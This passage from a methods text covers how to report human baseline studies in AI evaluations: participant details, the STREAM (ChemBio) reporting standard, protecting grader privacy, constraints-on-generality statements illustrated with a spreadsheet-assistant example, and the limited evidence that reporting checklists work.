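| Background | Counts for traits that could affect the result, such as language or experience with similar systems |
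| Individual results | Each person's average and number of attempts, and every attempt if that is safe |
| Group results | The number of people in each group, with an interval around its average |
| Analysis | Whether the interval allows for new people, new tasks or both |
| Scope | The people and tasks that the claim covers |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models, also covers many of these details. A report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each of its 28 criteria. To earn half a point for human scores, a report must give the number of participants and their qualifications. For a full point, it must also state how the team recruited them and anything likely to bias the sample, such as experts who all come from one research group. Other criteria cover the uncertainty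 in the human score and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test.

Under the standard, a report should also include how many people graded the answers, who they were and how closely they agreed. A company has to include the details of a human score in its own report, even if another team measured the score and described the participants elsewhere. This keeps the description with the score when later reports copy it.

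McCaslin and colleagues let teams leave out details that could identify individual graders. This matters more in a small pool, where "woman over 60 with a physics doctorate" may describe only one person. Each participant should have a random code that stays the same across all their records, so that other researchers can average or cluster by person. The code should not be an account number from a recruitment platform, which might connect the person to other studies. Teams can group traits into broad bands, such as ten-year age groups. If participants who work together could still recognise one another, the team can publish the individual averages without traits and report the traits only as totals.

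### Stating the scope of a claim

Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, proposed that every empirical paper in psychology state its target population and give reasons for thinking that the sample represents it. Few papers did so, which left readers to assume the broadest possible claim.

Under the definition in FORRT's *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, readers should treat any condition the statement omits as irrelevant to whether the result will replicate. A paper that never mentions its participants' experience therefore implies that experience doesn't matter. A follow-up, *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018), adds that such statements settle in advance what counts as repeating a study. A low score among beginners would contradict a claim by the company that "users" succeed 65% of the time, but not a claim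 limited to experienced spreadsheet users.

An overbroad report of the engineers' results might read: "Users complete 65% of spreadsheet tasks with our assistant." The data support a longer version:

> Six engineers at our company completed, on average, 65% of 20 spreadsheet tasks with the assistant. Individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. For engineers recruited in the same way, the 95% interval for the average on these tasks is 46% to 84%. All six use spreadsheets every day. We expect less experienced people to do worse, but we did not test any.

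The second version says nothing about whether the assistant helped, because nobody tried the tasks without it.

### Whether disclosure improves practice

Sceptics can reasonably object that such statements change little. A paragraph near the end of a paper adds no novices to the participant pool, and people who repeat the headline figure may never read it. Teams can also write a standard apology for their sample and keep recruiting from the same office. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a badly flawed evaluation can comply fully with their standard, which covers only the reporting. They try to prevent empty compliance by asking specific questions, such as what experience the question writers had, instead of requesting a general description of how the team developed the test.

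There is little evidence on whether checklists work. Several leading AI conferences have introduced them, but Pandita and colleagues consider their effect on reproducibility still unknown. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that improvements in reporting slowed in language research despite the 2022 checklist. This is discouraging but only weak evidence against checklists, because reporting might have stopped improving altogether without them.

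Publishing individual results is more clearly useful than publishing only a description, because other researchers can use the data. Qiu used other teams' published results to correct the intervals on SWE-bench, and as few as three earlier submissions were nearly as useful as ten. Human studies could build up similar data on how much people differ if each record has a participant code. A later team with only six participants could then use an estimate from these data instead of relying on its own.
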